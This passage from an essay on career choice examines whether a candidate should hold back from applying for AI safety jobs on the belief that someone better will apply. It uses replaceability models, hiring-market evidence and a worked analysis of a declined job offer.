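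McLennan's theorem also doesn't show which rule is best, or that people will find it. Under the table's assumptions, self-screening among 100 candidates improves the result only if self-ratings correlate with performance at more than about 0.14. If people hold back out of modesty that has nothing to do with ability, withdrawal is random and the result gets slightly worse. If the best people are the most doubtful, it could get much worse. So the case for the rule depends on who holds back in practice. It is weaker for small pools, where the rule gains at most 0.04 standard deviations and random withdrawal loses 0.15.

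### Which post to apply for

So far the candidates have all been considering the same job. In reality there are many jobs, and candidates also have to choose among them without seeing what the others choose.

Suppose 100 people each pick one of 100 posts at random, and each employer wants one person. The chance that a given post gets no applicant is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. So about 37 posts get no applicants, 37 get one each, and 26 get two or more. About 37 people end up without a job, even though there are enough posts for everyone. Burdett, Shi and Wright (2001), in *Pricing and Matching with Frictions*, analysed this problem for buyers who each choose one shop without knowing where the others will go. Some shops sell out while others have no customers, even though everyone acts sensibly.

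Applicants are probably spread less evenly in practice, because candidates tend to know the same few organisations. If half of the 100 people choose only among ten famous posts, and the other half choose at random among all 100, about 54 posts get no applicant.

Applying to several posts leaves fewer of them without applicants. If each person picks two posts, about 13 get no applicants, and if each picks five, the average is below one. But several employers may then choose the same person, who can accept only one offer, a problem Albrecht, Gautier and Vroman (2006) studied in *Equilibrium Directed Search with Multiple Applications*. If each employer makes one offer and gives up when the candidate refuses, the number of posts filled rises from about 63 with one application per person to about 68 with two, then falls to 64 with twenty.

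In that model, twenty applications each would leave nearly as many posts unfilled as one each. Real employers usually do better, because they can offer the job to the runner-up when their first choice declines. If they keep going down the list, almost every post gets filled when candidates send twenty applications each. The advice to apply widely therefore depends on employers keeping a good list of runners-up and on candidates saying promptly which offer they will accept.

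A candidate who thinks a famous organisation already has plenty of good applicants may well be right. She can respond more usefully by also applying to a less well-known employer, which may have no other suitable applicant. Ruth has instead applied for nothing, so both employers have one applicant fewer.

### Single-player thinking

80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* describes a "single-player" approach, in which each person looks for the best thing to do on the assumption that everyone else will carry on as before. This is reasonable if the others won't notice or care what you do, but it goes wrong in a community whose members share your aims and respond to you.

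Simple replaceability ignores what the runner-up goes on to do. 80,000 Hours says it often sees people leave this out, and that it does the same in its own impact estimates to be conservative.

Donors can face the same problem as Ruth. Each would rather give to a charity that nobody else will fund, so each waits to see whether someone else will. 80,000 Hours compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, although both would do better if they cooperated. The charity usually gets its money in the end, but its managers spend months on fundraising that they could have spent on their work. Waiting is riskier for a candidate, because she can't apply after the deadline, while a donor can still give later.

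One of the article's remedies is a threshold rule, under which donors fund any charity that is clearly good enough for the community to fund, up to half of its funding gap, without working out who else might. Michael and Akash's advice to apply for anything above a rough standard is a similar rule for candidates. The main advantage of both rules is that people can follow them without guessing what others will do.

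For careers in general, 80,000 Hours recommends the "portfolio approach". You list the best opportunities open to the whole community, work out how its members should ideally divide them up, and then ask how you can bring the actual division closer to that. Because the aim is to fill the whole set of posts well, this may mean taking a job that someone else would have taken.

### Charlie, Dora and comparative advantage

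Comparative advantage matters a lot in the portfolio approach. Suppose a research job and an outreach job are open, and two people could each do either.

| | Outreach | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie | 1 | 2 |
| Dora | 2 | 10 |

Dora is better at both jobs. She can produce ten units of research or two of outreach, while Charlie can produce two of research or one of outreach. If they both follow the rule of doing what they're best at, both will want the research post. But they produce 11 units between them if Dora does research and Charlie does outreach, and only 4 if they swap. Dora would give up five units of research for each unit of outreach, while Charlie would give up only two.

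Charlie doesn't need to hold back from the research job. If he and Dora apply for both posts, both employers will rank Dora first. She takes the research job, the outreach employer turns to Charlie, and they reach the best division without either of them knowing the numbers in the table. This fails if Dora accepts the outreach job, perhaps because that offer came first, or if she never applies for the research job because she has heard how keen Charlie is. Dora's choice matters most, and she can make it most easily when she has both offers.

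80,000 Hours gives a more realistic version. In it, you are a good software engineer who could donate part of your salary, but you are only average at operations, the work of running an organisation. Another person could do the same operations job or go into finance and earn more than you could. The best arrangement is for you to take the operations job, even though it suits you less, so that the other person can earn and donate more.

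80,000 Hours suggests finding out whether you are in this position by asking the people who are hiring how your strengths and weaknesses compare with those of other applicants. Surveys of which skills are common or scarce in the community can also help, although the one the article cites dates from 2019. The article admits that all of this is difficult, and that what matters is the future mix of skills, which people can only guess.

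### When nobody else responds

A rule can be good for a group without giving one member a reason to follow it. Suppose Ann has trained for work on preventing pandemics but now thinks AI safety is far more important. Ben has trained in AI safety but now thinks preventing pandemics is far more important. Each could retrain, which would take several years. If they could make a deal, both would stay in their current fields, because each would get more of what they care about from the other's expertise than from starting over in a new field.

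But Ann will probably never meet someone like Ben, and her staying in pandemic work won't lead a stranger to stay in AI safety. So she has no one to trade with, and by her own standards she should retrain. A norm of following one's comparative advantage would help people like Ann and Ben, but she would do almost nothing to establish it by following it herself.

80,000 Hours largely accepts this. It describes two extremes, one in which everyone else's choices are fixed and one in which everybody would willingly swap jobs. It thinks real communities fall in between. The less people respond to each other, the less weight it puts on comparative advantage. Its 2016 article advises people in a badly coordinated community to focus on what they are best at compared with people in general.

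The objection is weaker for two candidates who want the same AI safety post. Ann and Ben each gain by breaking their deal because they disagree about what matters. Ruth and Imran mostly have the same goal, so by McLennan's theorem neither can gain by breaking the best rule while the other follows it.

Other candidates also respond to Ruth, even if they have never heard of a norm, because her answer to an offer affects what the runner-up does next. The hiring process coordinates them, as it did Charlie and Dora, but only if they have applied.

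## What do candidates know about each other, and who holds back?

Before she applies, Ruth can judge the competition only from what employers, training programmes and other job seekers make public. In 2025 and 2026, some employers complained that they couldn't find good people, while candidates complained that they couldn't find jobs. Both complaints can be accurate, because they are often about different jobs, and because an employer can have hundreds of applicants and nobody it wants to hire.

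### Junior researchers

Many people now enter AI safety research through fellowships, where they do research under a mentor for a few months. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of writing about hiring in the field up to late April 2026, many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and 2,000 to 2,500 people should finish one in 2026. The 3% figure comes from the reviewer's own research, which was unpublished at the time.

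The percentage understates a person's overall chance of getting a place, because people apply to several programmes. If every fellowship took 3% of applicants, there would be between 67,000 and 83,000 applications for those 2,000 to 2,500 places. Someone who applied to five fellowships, with a 3% chance at each, would have about a one in seven chance of getting at least one place.

A low acceptance rate doesn't prove that a strong runner-up is waiting. Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so some may reject 97% of applicants and still have empty places. Such programmes hire by threshold, so an applicant who clears the bar displaces nobody. The reviewer suspects that fellowships also lose promising people for fairly random reasons.

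The crowding is clearer after the fellowship. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 fellows went on to work on AI safety. If every programme had the same rate, up to 2,000 of this year's fellows would enter the field, though the reviewer thinks short or remote programmes may do worse.

Few advertised posts are meant for junior candidates. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) uses data from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations, which had 69 roles open on 17 June 2026. Only 6% of the roles, about four, had a title such as "intern" or "junior" or asked for no more than two years' experience. 46% had an explicitly senior title, such as director or chief of staff.

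Beginners could probably get more than four of the 69 roles, because nearly half had neither mark and some of those may be open to them. Only 11 roles stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median was four years. But employers also fill many posts without advertising them, which makes entry harder than the adverts suggest. The sample is small, covering eight employers on one day.

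Competition for AI safety jobs isn't new. A machine learning PhD student who applied for several in 2022 expected to find one easily, because people kept saying the field was short of researchers. By 2023 the same person was hiring for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and reported far more good applicants than posts. Employers could choose people who would be useful almost from the first day. Even a top-five applicant for a post was more likely to get a rejection than an offer.

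After each rejection, the Apollo recruiter suspected that the employer had made a mistake, until they found out who got the job and saw that the person was clearly a better fit. Of all these accounts, this one best supports Ruth's belief that someone better will apply. But the recruiter could make that comparison only after applying, when the employers had already compared the candidates.

### People who can work without supervision

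Employers who complain of a shortage mostly mean a shortage of experienced people. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described many talented juniors and too few senior researchers to supervise them. Each senior person can mentor only a few juniors well, so an organisation may refuse to hire more juniors even when it has the money. It becomes extremely selective and takes those who need the least help.

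The interviewees put most weight on a reference from someone they trust who has worked directly with the candidate, which they found more informative than credentials, interviews or publications. They had little use for ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". So even in a pool of 300 applicants, a candidate may be one of only three with a reference the employer trusts.

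The companies that build the most advanced models separate safety research from the work of putting safety measures into products, and they fill many of the product jobs with their own engineers. An outsider who won one of these product jobs would probably displace an insider, who might go back to making the company's models more capable. The runner-up's other work could therefore be harmful, and in the earlier table this input changed the answer most.

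BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI risk, describes a similar shortage in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The hiring managers it spoke to struggled most to find people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about the problem. They didn't insist on years in AI safety, since few people have them, but they wanted a strong record on similar work elsewhere.

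Some shortages are more specific. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, summarised an 80,000 Hours survey of 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. The leaders found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Several thought one to three years of relevant experience plus a short course or fellowship could be enough for jobs outside technical research. If a post needs a European citizen, the runner-up is the next suitable European citizen, however many Americans want to work on AI safety.

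Governance posts often have such restrictions. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists residence in Washington or Brussels, citizenship, security clearance, and a law or policy degree. Some governance fellowships also left places empty. But little public information exists about what governance employers need, and the MATS interviews included only a few of them.

A senior hire can also make room for other people. In the earlier table's case where the employer would fill the post without you only half the time, your work is worth 100 in the job and 50 elsewhere, the runner-up's is worth 90 and 40, and taking the job adds 25. If you or the runner-up would also supervise two juniors, each of whom would do 30 units more good there than elsewhere, the job is worth 160 with you in it and 150 with her, and the gain rises to 160 + 0.5 × (40 − 150) − 50 = 55. If the employer were certain to fill the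 post, the gain would still be zero, because she would supervise the juniors just as well. So the shortage matters to a candidate mainly because it makes an empty post more likely.

### One employer with money and empty desks

METR, a non-profit that tests what the most advanced AI models can do without human help, is much like the employer Ruth has in mind. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers because it lacked talent, not money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reported the interview in September 2026. METR had around 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

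METR had sounded more cheerful in the summer. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) credits "strong interest from candidates" and generous donors for its recent hires, who included researchers from top PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. Organisations use progress reports to share good news, and a chief executive who is recruiting has reason to stress the shortage. But the two accounts are consistent if METR hires every good enough person it can find and still wants more.

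Its advertising suggests the same. In an advert with no closing date, METR encouraged people to apply even if their background didn't look like a perfect fit, because it preferred reading more applications to missing someone promising. If Ruth's non-profit works like this, it might hire all three of the people she met at the conference instead of choosing one.

### Hundreds of applicants, few who fit

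The evidence is most confusing for generalists, who work in areas such as operations, recruitment, communications and programme management. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports, based on anecdotes, that many generalist openings attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. In a small set of 2026 interviews, several people who run AI safety organisations said that open hiring rounds had brought in few applicants, or applicants who knew too little about the field. Most of them relied on personal connections. The leader of one small research organisation had found the right person through a referral and had no shortage.

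Generalists who can't get in give a different account. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, described six months of trying. She had redesigned websites for two AI safety organisations without pay, taken courses and attended conferences. Career advisers told her that the field needed her skills, but she had only some promising leads and no confirmed paid work. One reader replied that if demand were really so large, people wouldn't have to work unpaid for months to get a job, and suggested saying instead that the field lacks highly skilled generalists.

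Employers may be right that most of these applicants couldn't do the job. If so, the next candidate is much worse than a good one, or doesn't exist. Employers may also be rejecting capable people whose experience they don't know how to judge, as some of the interviewers suspected. In that case there is somebody equally good among the applicants, but she isn't the runner-up because the employer won't hire her, so a candidate who holds back for her sake doesn't help her.

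### Why the number of applicants says so little

The table shows why Ruth shouldn't infer much from the number of applicants. Suppose each of the other applicants has the same chance of being someone the employer would hire. The third column gives the chance that the employer wouldn't hire any of them. The last column gives the resulting gain, with the other values as in the starting case.

| Other applicants | Share the employer would hire | Chance that none of them qualifies | Gain from taking the job |
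|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 20% | 0.2% | 0 |
| 29 | 10% | 5% | +2 |
| 299 | 1% | 5% | +2 |
| 299 | 0.3% | 41% | +20 |
| 299 | 0.1% | 74% | +37 |

A candidate faces as much competition from 30 applicants if 10% are suitable as from 300 if 1% are. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that "almost none" of the applicants for a generalist post meet expectations, but the true share could easily be 1% or 0.1%. Whether the post is likely to stay empty depends on which it is, and Ruth can't tell from the number of applicants. She would do better to ask the employer how many people it would have been happy to hire in its last round, and whether it filled the post.

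Candidates also lack good evidence of each other's ability. Ruth knows her two acquaintances from conversation and could look up their CVs, but she can't see how they would do on a long test task. A researcher who selects participants for MATS called judging people by their CVs "super noisy" and learns vastly more from a ten-hour task. That researcher accepts many people who look mediocre on paper and turns down others who look impressive.

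The published accounts of a shortage aren't independent of each other. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, whose reviewer had been in the field for four months, warns that its material comes largely from MATS and from staff of Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Coefficient Giving also funds MATS and 80,000 Hours. MATS and BlueDot train people for these jobs, so a finding that the field needs better-trained people is in their interest. The accounts may still be right, and it would be odd for employers to spend money on training people they didn't need. But twenty sources that repeat the same few hiring managers are weaker evidence than twenty separate observations.

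### Role by role

With that caution, the evidence supports different guesses for different jobs.

| Role | Is "someone equally good will apply" a fair guess? |
|---|---|
| Junior research post | Usually. Fellowships produce many candidates with similar training, and few posts are open to them. |
| Place on a fellowship | Fair if the programme fills every place, but not if it leaves some empty. |
| Senior researcher or research manager | Often not. Employers say these are among the hardest people to find. |
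| Head of operations or chief of staff | Often not, because few candidates have both experience and knowledge of the field. |
| Junior operations or communications post | Fair for someone with ordinary skills and little knowledge of AI safety, less so for someone with more of both. |
| Policy post with citizenship, language or clearance rules | Probably not, though there is little public evidence. |
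| Information security post | Probably not. Demand is high and few programmes train people for it. |
| Grantmaker | Often not. An estimated 30 to 60 people do this work on AI safety worldwide. |

A candidate may reasonably guess that someone equally good will apply, but that is only a guess about p, the chance that the employer fills the post without her, and R, the value of the runner-up's work. It doesn't settle what she would do otherwise. For junior research posts, though, the crowd of applicants also worsens her alternatives, because a fellow who misses one post has many rivals for the next. A graduate with an equally useful alternative should take Ruth's argument more seriously than Ruth needs to.

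Ruth doesn't fit neatly into the table. Like many fellowship applicants, she has done only a year of AI safety work, in the evenings. But she is a software engineer, and the hiring managers whom BlueDot interviewed wanted engineers who had shipped good code in demanding organisations. The MATS interviewees reported that experienced engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than juniors, who often accept bad code uncritically. Ruth compared herself with her acquaintances only on how fast they read research papers. If her years at the payments company taught her to build reliable systems, she may have a skill that they lack.

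### What makes people apply

Nobody has counted the people who hold back from AI safety jobs, but economists have run experiments on what makes people apply for jobs in general. The closest to Ruth's situation is Gee (2019), *The More You Know*, a field experiment on LinkedIn with 2.3 million people, some of whom could see how many others had applied for a job. Seeing the number made people 3.5% more likely to finish an application, so about 1,035 people would finish for every 1,000 who would have done so without it. The effect was larger for women.

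Seeing how many others had applied didn't, on the whole, deter people. That is mild evidence against the idea that candidates are generally eager to make room for others. But the number can have several effects at once, such as lowering people's estimate of their chances, reassuring them that the job is worth having, or reducing their uncertainty. The average also doesn't show whether some people saw the number and left. Most people on LinkedIn want a job for their own sake, and would have no reason to be glad that a stranger might do it better.

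Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni (2024), in *Whether to Apply*, studied the choice between easier work and more challenging work with higher rewards. In fields that people associate with men, qualified women were less likely to apply for the harder work than equally qualified men. More of the qualified women applied when the researchers made the required qualifications clearer, both in a controlled experiment and in a real labour market.

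This result matters in AI safety because job adverts in the field are often vague about requirements. Of the 69 roles in AIS Hiring Snapshot, 58 gave no minimum years of experience. Those adverts don't shut anyone out with a number, but they leave each reader to decide what "strong" or "experienced" means, and a modest reader will set the standard higher than a confident one.

In a randomised experiment with Uber, Abraham, Hallermeier and Stein (*Words Matter*, 2024) cut optional qualifications from adverts for corporate jobs and toned down the language about the others. More people applied, though the jobs and the employer were the same, so the original wording had put some people off.

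Employers in AI safety know about this problem and find it hard to solve. In a comment on Marais's post, Ben West, who hires generalists, described several ways to ask for highly skilled people and the drawbacks of each. "If you can do X, then you should apply" is best in principle, but X is hard to describe objectively, so who applies ends up depending on self-confidence. "If you have done X" is easier to judge but excludes people who could do X but haven't had the chance. Putting "senior" in the title deters talented young people and attracts older people without the talent. Asking friends for recommendations works well, but then he never hires anyone from outside his circle.

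Another reader, Mark Aiken, said he would apply for a job as an HR manager at a growing organisation because he has done most of that work before. If the same employer advertised for an "HR specialist" and listed compliance in several countries, he would screen himself out. That might be right in his case, but if the employer mostly needed someone to run recruitment, the second advert would have put off a suitable candidate.

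### Are the people who stay out weaker?

Candidates who hold back are probably slightly weaker on average. If people's self-ratings correlate with their performance at 0.26, the figure Zell and Krizan found for vocational skills, the half of candidates who rate themselves lowest will perform about 0.4 standard deviations worse on average than the other half. The earlier model, in which self-screening slightly improved the hire, is based on this difference.

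The two halves overlap a great deal in ability, though. With the same correlation, about a third of the best tenth of candidates would be in the half with lower self-ratings. In a pool of 100, the best candidate would have about a one in four chance of being in that half. An employer with good tests would want her to apply, though one with poor tests might never notice that she hadn't.

The experiments suggest that the real link with ability is sometimes weaker than this. Coffman and colleagues compared women and men with similar qualifications, so those qualifications can't explain the difference in who applied. At Uber, changing the wording alone changed people's decisions. Whether someone applies depends partly on how she reads an advert, which may have little to do with how well she would do the job.

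Money and stamina also affect who drops out. Karen Maria Alston, who is also trying to move into AI safety, asked under Marais's post whether the field was selecting people who can afford long periods of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. One of her career mentors was leaving because she needed an income. Rodriguez, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, urges 80,000 Hours readers to apply for several AI safety jobs before Christmas, and admits that many people drop out once they see how much work the move takes. Some of them lack commitment, but others have children to support or rent to pay, which is no evidence about their talent.

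Stories about successful people who doubted themselves support the same conclusion, but more weakly than they seem to. Aird's two offers in 2019 were for jobs he hadn't expected to suit him, and the Apollo recruiter thinks many people, especially those who feel like impostors, set the bar for applying too high. Hirers hear such stories only from doubters who applied, and don't know how many of the others were right to doubt themselves. The stories do show that capable people can doubt themselves, so self-doubt is a poor reason not to apply when an application takes an hour or two.

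A nudge from someone else can help for the same reason. The Apollo recruiter advises people who are afraid of rejection to have a friend send the application with them. Others may also see strengths that a candidate can't. Rodriguez describes a colleague who built his own website to match people with AI safety jobs. Someone who saw it recommended him to 80,000 Hours, which hired him. A friend who knows Ruth's work has at least some evidence besides Ruth's opinion of herself.

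### Telling self-doubt from replaceability

None of these experiments isolates replaceability as a motive. Gee varied what people knew about the number of rivals, but not what they believed about who would do the job if they didn't, or whether they cared who did. The studies of adverts changed what people thought the employer wanted. In the data, a candidate who doesn't apply because she expects to fail looks the same as one who doesn't apply because she wants someone better to get the job.

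An experiment could separate these motives. An employer could send the same advert to several thousand people who want to work on AI safety, adding for some of them a true sentence about one of its last two hiring rounds. One group would read that a round had ended with several people the employer would gladly have hired, another would read that a round had ended with no one it wanted to hire, and a third would read nothing about past rounds. The employer would also have to ask people how likely they thought they were to get an offer, because the sentences would change that too. If people with the same estimate of their own chances applied less often after reading that others could fill the post, some of them would be holding back for the sake of the result. Without such a study, estimates of how common this motive is rest on anecdotes, such as Tee's account of clients who feared that somebody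 better must exist.

Candidates can easily confuse the two motives in themselves, too. Ruth can conclude that "someone better will apply" without knowing anything about the other candidates, just because she thinks poorly of herself. That reason sounds more generous than "I'm afraid they'll say no". The commenter who made the best case for holding back also noticed this risk.

How a candidate responds to new facts can help distinguish concern about replaceability from self-doubt. A candidate concerned about replaceability should want to know who else is applying, because her decision depends on it. She should be more willing to apply if the employer says it left the post empty last time, and she should have some idea of the other useful work she would do instead. New facts about rivals will make little difference to a candidate who mainly doubts herself, because if one rival drops out, she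 will think of another.

Ruth could test this on herself by asking her two acquaintances whether they will apply. If both say no and she then applies, she was holding back because of them. If she instead starts imagining a third engineer who is also quicker than she is, she was holding back because she doubted her own ability, which the work test would measure better than she can.

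## Is turning down an offer different from never applying?

Suppose Ruth applies after all and the non-profit offers her the job. She still suspects that someone else ought to have it. If she declines for that reason, she is still holding back, but she can get much better information before declining than she could before applying, and a mistake at this stage is worse for other people.

Before Ruth applied, "someone better" could be any engineer she had ever met. Now the non-profit has compared her with the other applicants and put her first. Imran matters to her decision only if he applied and came second. There may be no runner-up, and Ruth can ask the non-profit whether there is one.

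### What to ask the employer

To use the formula for the gain from taking the job, Ruth has to guess three things: how likely the employer is to fill the post without her (p), and what the runner-up's work would be worth in the job (R) and elsewhere (E). The employer knows more than she does about all three, but knows some much better than others.

| Question | What it helps her estimate | What the employer knows |
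|---|---|---|
| If I say no, will you offer the job to someone else from this round? | p | Nearly everything, unless the runner-up refuses too |
| How soon would you need to ask that person? | The cost of taking time to decide | A good deal, if the runner-up has mentioned other offers |
| How far behind me are they, and at what? | R | Test scores and impressions, which predict performance only moderately well |
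| What would they do if you didn't hire them? | E | Often very little |
| Would you hire us both if you could find the money? | Whether she displaces anyone | Nearly everything |

CEA's main recruiter wrote that anyone with an offer who wonders whether they are replaceable should "just ask". The recruiter added that when two candidates were close, CEA would "generally be happy to be transparent about the situation".

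The question about hiring both candidates matters because the number of posts may not be fixed. Todd (2017), in *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?*, told a conference audience that donors had money to spare, so a charity that found an extra person worth hiring could often raise the funds for their salary. METR says it lacks talent, not money, which suggests that some AI safety employers are still in that position.

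In the same talk, Todd suggested asking employers how large a yearly donation from you they would value as much as having you in the job. 80,000 Hours had asked 12 organisations, and the amounts were far more than most people could donate. An employer who answers carefully will already have subtracted what the runner-up would do for it, so its answer is a money value for V − p × R. In the starting case, V − p × R is 100 − 0.8 × 90, or 28. To find the gain for the world, the candidate then has to add the runner-up's likely work elsewhere (0.8 × 40, or 32) and subtract her own alternative (50), which leaves 10.

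### How far to believe the answers

The non-profit's staff have spent weeks choosing Ruth and want her to say yes. Even an honest recruiter who has just persuaded colleagues that she is the best will tend to remember a wide gap between her and the next-best candidate. Todd warned that the 12 organisations might have overstated their figures.

Ruth should put more weight on answers about facts than on answers about merit. An employer who says "we have a second candidate and would ring her tomorrow" would be lying if that were false, and most people don't like to lie. "You were far ahead of everyone" is easy to say and believe, and nobody will check it. Ruth can also ask what happened the last time someone declined an offer, which the employer only has to remember. At her final interview, before the employer had any reason to win her over, she could have asked how the previous round ended.

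The employer can't tell Ruth everything, either. It shouldn't name the runner-up, or repeat what that person said in an interview about savings or other applications. So Ruth will probably get the vaguest answer to her most important question, which is what the runner-up would do next. She might learn more by asking something narrower, such as whether the employer could recommend the runner-up to anyone else who is hiring.

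In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd expected the runner-up for a job to do something else useful. His colleague Arden Koehler objected that if organisations could absorb only so many people, the runner-up might find no good role left. Todd agreed that this could happen, and thought that nobody could settle the question without the details of the particular case. A candidate can get some of those details after receiving an offer, but almost none before applying.

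### The people Todd saw decline

In his 2017 talk, Todd said he had seen cases where someone didn't take a job because they thought they were replaceable, so someone else "had to be pulled out" of a similarly important job to do it.

This is first-hand testimony, but Todd didn't say who these people were, how many cases he had seen, or whether anyone filled the jobs that the replacements left. The replacements may have been better or worse at their new jobs. "Didn't take" could also cover someone who withdrew before any offer. And Todd was arguing against simple replaceability, which he told the audience he wanted to "stamp out", so he had reason to remember the cases that supported him.

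Still, nothing in the story is surprising, and it shows when declining does the most damage. If the runner-up already has a job as useful as this one, E equals R, and the gain from taking the job is just V − A, whatever p is. With the other starting values unchanged, the gain is 50, five times the gain in the starting case. The loss from declining would be smaller if someone good quickly filled the job the runner-up left.

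Todd also described a case in which leaving the job to someone else seems to have worked. When 80,000 Hours was new, he and a colleague called Matt were both thinking of working there. Matt could earn much more than Todd elsewhere, and Todd seemed better suited to running the organisation. So Matt took the higher earnings, became one of the organisation's largest early donors, and helped to start several other charities with his donations. Todd, who got the job, is not a neutral judge of how this turned out. Unlike Ruth, though, Matt knew the other candidate's abilities and plans and had something valuable to do instead.

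### One offer against four chances

Most people who turn down an offer are hoping for a better one. Grilo (2025) published a full calculation of such a choice in *Expected value of rejecting a job offer when there are other ongoing applications*, and his answer depends heavily on how replaceable he thought he was.

An organisation that Grilo doesn't name wanted a founding researcher for a project to steer donors in India towards cost-effective charities. On 20 January it invited him to the next stage, on condition that he would accept an offer if he got one, and gave him until the following day to decide. He thought a formal offer was likely, and he had other applications under way.

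He compared the value of a year in the offered job with the value of refusing it. To calculate the value of refusing, he multiplied the value of a year in each of the other jobs by the chance that he would end up in it, and added the results. He would end up in a job if he got that offer and none of the better ones. He measured value in extra dollars for the Shrimp Welfare Project, a charity that works on the treatment of farmed shrimp. Each job was worth the amount by which he would outperform the second-best hire, plus whatever he could donate from his salary.

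| Job | Value of a year | Chance of ending up there | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund manager, Animal Welfare Fund | $211,000 | 5.6% | $11,700 |
| Research analyst, Ark Philanthropy | $45,000 | 4.7% | $2,120 |
| Operations associate, Epoch AI | $21,900 | 4.5% | $983 |
| Operations associate, Giving What We Can | $12,000 | 4.3% | $511 |
| **Refusing the offer (all four)** | | **19%** | **$15,300** |
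| **Accepting the offer** | **$12,800** | **100%** | **$12,800** |

Refusing comes out 1.20 times as valuable as accepting. Yet about four times in five Grilo would get none of the other four jobs, and more than three-quarters of the value of refusing comes from one post that he had a 1 in 18 chance of getting. (There is also a small slip in the value of the offered job, where he multiplied by $3.1 million after explaining that the figure was $3.33 million. Correcting it lowers the ratio to about 1.15.)

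The result depends mainly on Grilo's assumed lead over the second-best fund manager. The fund had granted $930,000 in 2024 to help shrimp and wild animals. Grilo assumed that he would do better than the next candidate by the equivalent of moving 20% of that, $186,000, to the Shrimp Welfare Project. He gave no evidence for the 20%, and a reader called it high because a post like that probably attracts very similar candidates. If Grilo's lead in the fund manager and analyst jobs were below about 16%, and nothing else changed, accepting would be better. At the 5% that the EA Forum commenter guessed for a typical winner, refusing would be worth only half as much as accepting. If his lead in the offered job, which he estimated separately, shrinks in the same proportion, the threshold falls to about 7%.

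The same reader found that Grilo had wrongly counted $10,000 of donations from a fallback job as a maths tutor, when the income would only have covered his living costs. Removing it cut the ratio from 1.67 to 1.20. The reader also objected that the fund, its donors and the shrimp charity could each claim credit for the same $186,000, and estimated Grilo's fair share at $5,580. Grilo partly accepted this and halved the value of his direct work, which gave a ratio of 1.07, but later returned to 1.20. He was right to do so, because he was choosing between his own actions and needed the difference that each would make, provided that the donors and charities would behave the same way whichever he chose. Dividing up the credit is sensible when the aim is to avoid counting one achievement several times.

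A more serious problem is that Grilo relied on simple replaceability. He gave no value to what the people he displaced would do instead, and he didn't allow for the chance that a post would stay empty without him. Both omissions favour refusing, because he would certainly displace someone by accepting the offered job if its runner-up was waiting, but had only a 19% chance of displacing anyone from the other jobs. If each displaced person would go on to do work worth about $3,100 on his scale, accepting and refusing would be equally good. Grilo also mentioned an omission that favours accepting, since he hadn't counted his further applications.

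He refused mainly for other reasons. Most of the research would have been about human welfare, he didn't know whether the projects it recommended would do good or harm, and he expected to find it demotivating. He offered to volunteer eight hours a week on animal welfare instead, but the organisation said no. His figures don't measure the value of AI safety work, because he valued every job by its benefit to animals. He counted the job at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, only for the salary he could give away. Someone in AI safety could still use his method if she also counted the work the runner-up would do elsewhere and tried several values for her own lead over the runner-up.

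### The cost of a late no

If Ruth had never applied, the non-profit would have made its offer to the runner-up straight away, but if she declines now, the runner-up may have taken another job. Aird points out that near-winners often get another offer at about the same time. That is reassuring for a candidate who accepts, but it should worry one who declines.

If the runner-up is no longer available, the non-profit may have to start again. Another round like the earlier example with 300 applicants takes 200 hours of staff time and 720 hours of applicants' time. If the post also stays empty for four more months, 600 hours of work don't get done. That makes 1,520 hours lost, for a job that lasts 3,600 hours. If the chance of this is one in four, declining loses 380 hours on average. In the starting case, taking the job adds 10 units, or 360 hours over two years, so the risk of delay roughly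 doubles the loss from declining.

Searches for senior people can take much more work. According to the *Progress report on CEA's search for a new CEO*, the search committee approached more than 150 potential candidates and guessed that some of the strongest would not have applied on their own. Ruth's post is much easier to fill, but a head of operations or a senior researcher who declines at the last moment could easily leave an employer facing a search like this.

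The risk grows with every week a candidate spends deciding. It is worst if she accepts and then pulls out, because by then the employer has probably turned the runner-up away. Ruth should raise her doubts on the day she gets the offer.

### Withdrawing, declining and choosing

A candidate who is going to say no saves the most time by withdrawing early. If Ruth drops out before the work trial, she saves 20 hours of her own time and 15 of the non-profit's, and someone else can have the trial. This makes sense if she has a practical obstacle, such as being unable to move to another city. It makes little sense if she wants to step aside for somebody better, because she would be leaving just before the employer finds out who is better.

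If she has the offer and still has doubts, she can tell the non-profit that she would like the job and will certainly take it if the post would otherwise stay empty. She can add that she would be happy for them to hire someone nearly as good who has no other way to stay in the field. The employer, which knows far more than she does about p and R, can then decide. Some employers will take this as a lack of enthusiasm, and they may not know what the runner-up would do otherwise. But unlike a plain refusal, this answer can't accidentally leave the post empty.

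If she declines outright, she should say why, so that the non-profit doesn't conclude that its salary is too low. She doesn't know who the runner-up is, but she can urge the employer to ring that person the same day. She can also suggest Imran if he hasn't applied.

A candidate with two offers has to refuse one, so asking who would replace her is most useful at this stage. Suppose a well-known organisation and a small one both want her. Her work would be worth 100 at the first and 80 at the second. The runner-up for each job would do work worth 10 less than hers in that job, and worth 40 elsewhere. If both employers have a 0.9 chance of filling the post without her, taking the first job adds 100 + 0.9 × (40 − 90) = 55, and taking the second adds 80 + 0.9 × (40 − 70) = 53, so the two are nearly equal. If the small organisation has only a 0.3 chance of finding someone else, taking the second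 job adds 71, and she should take it even though she would do better work at the first. She can ask each employer how likely it is to fill the post without her.

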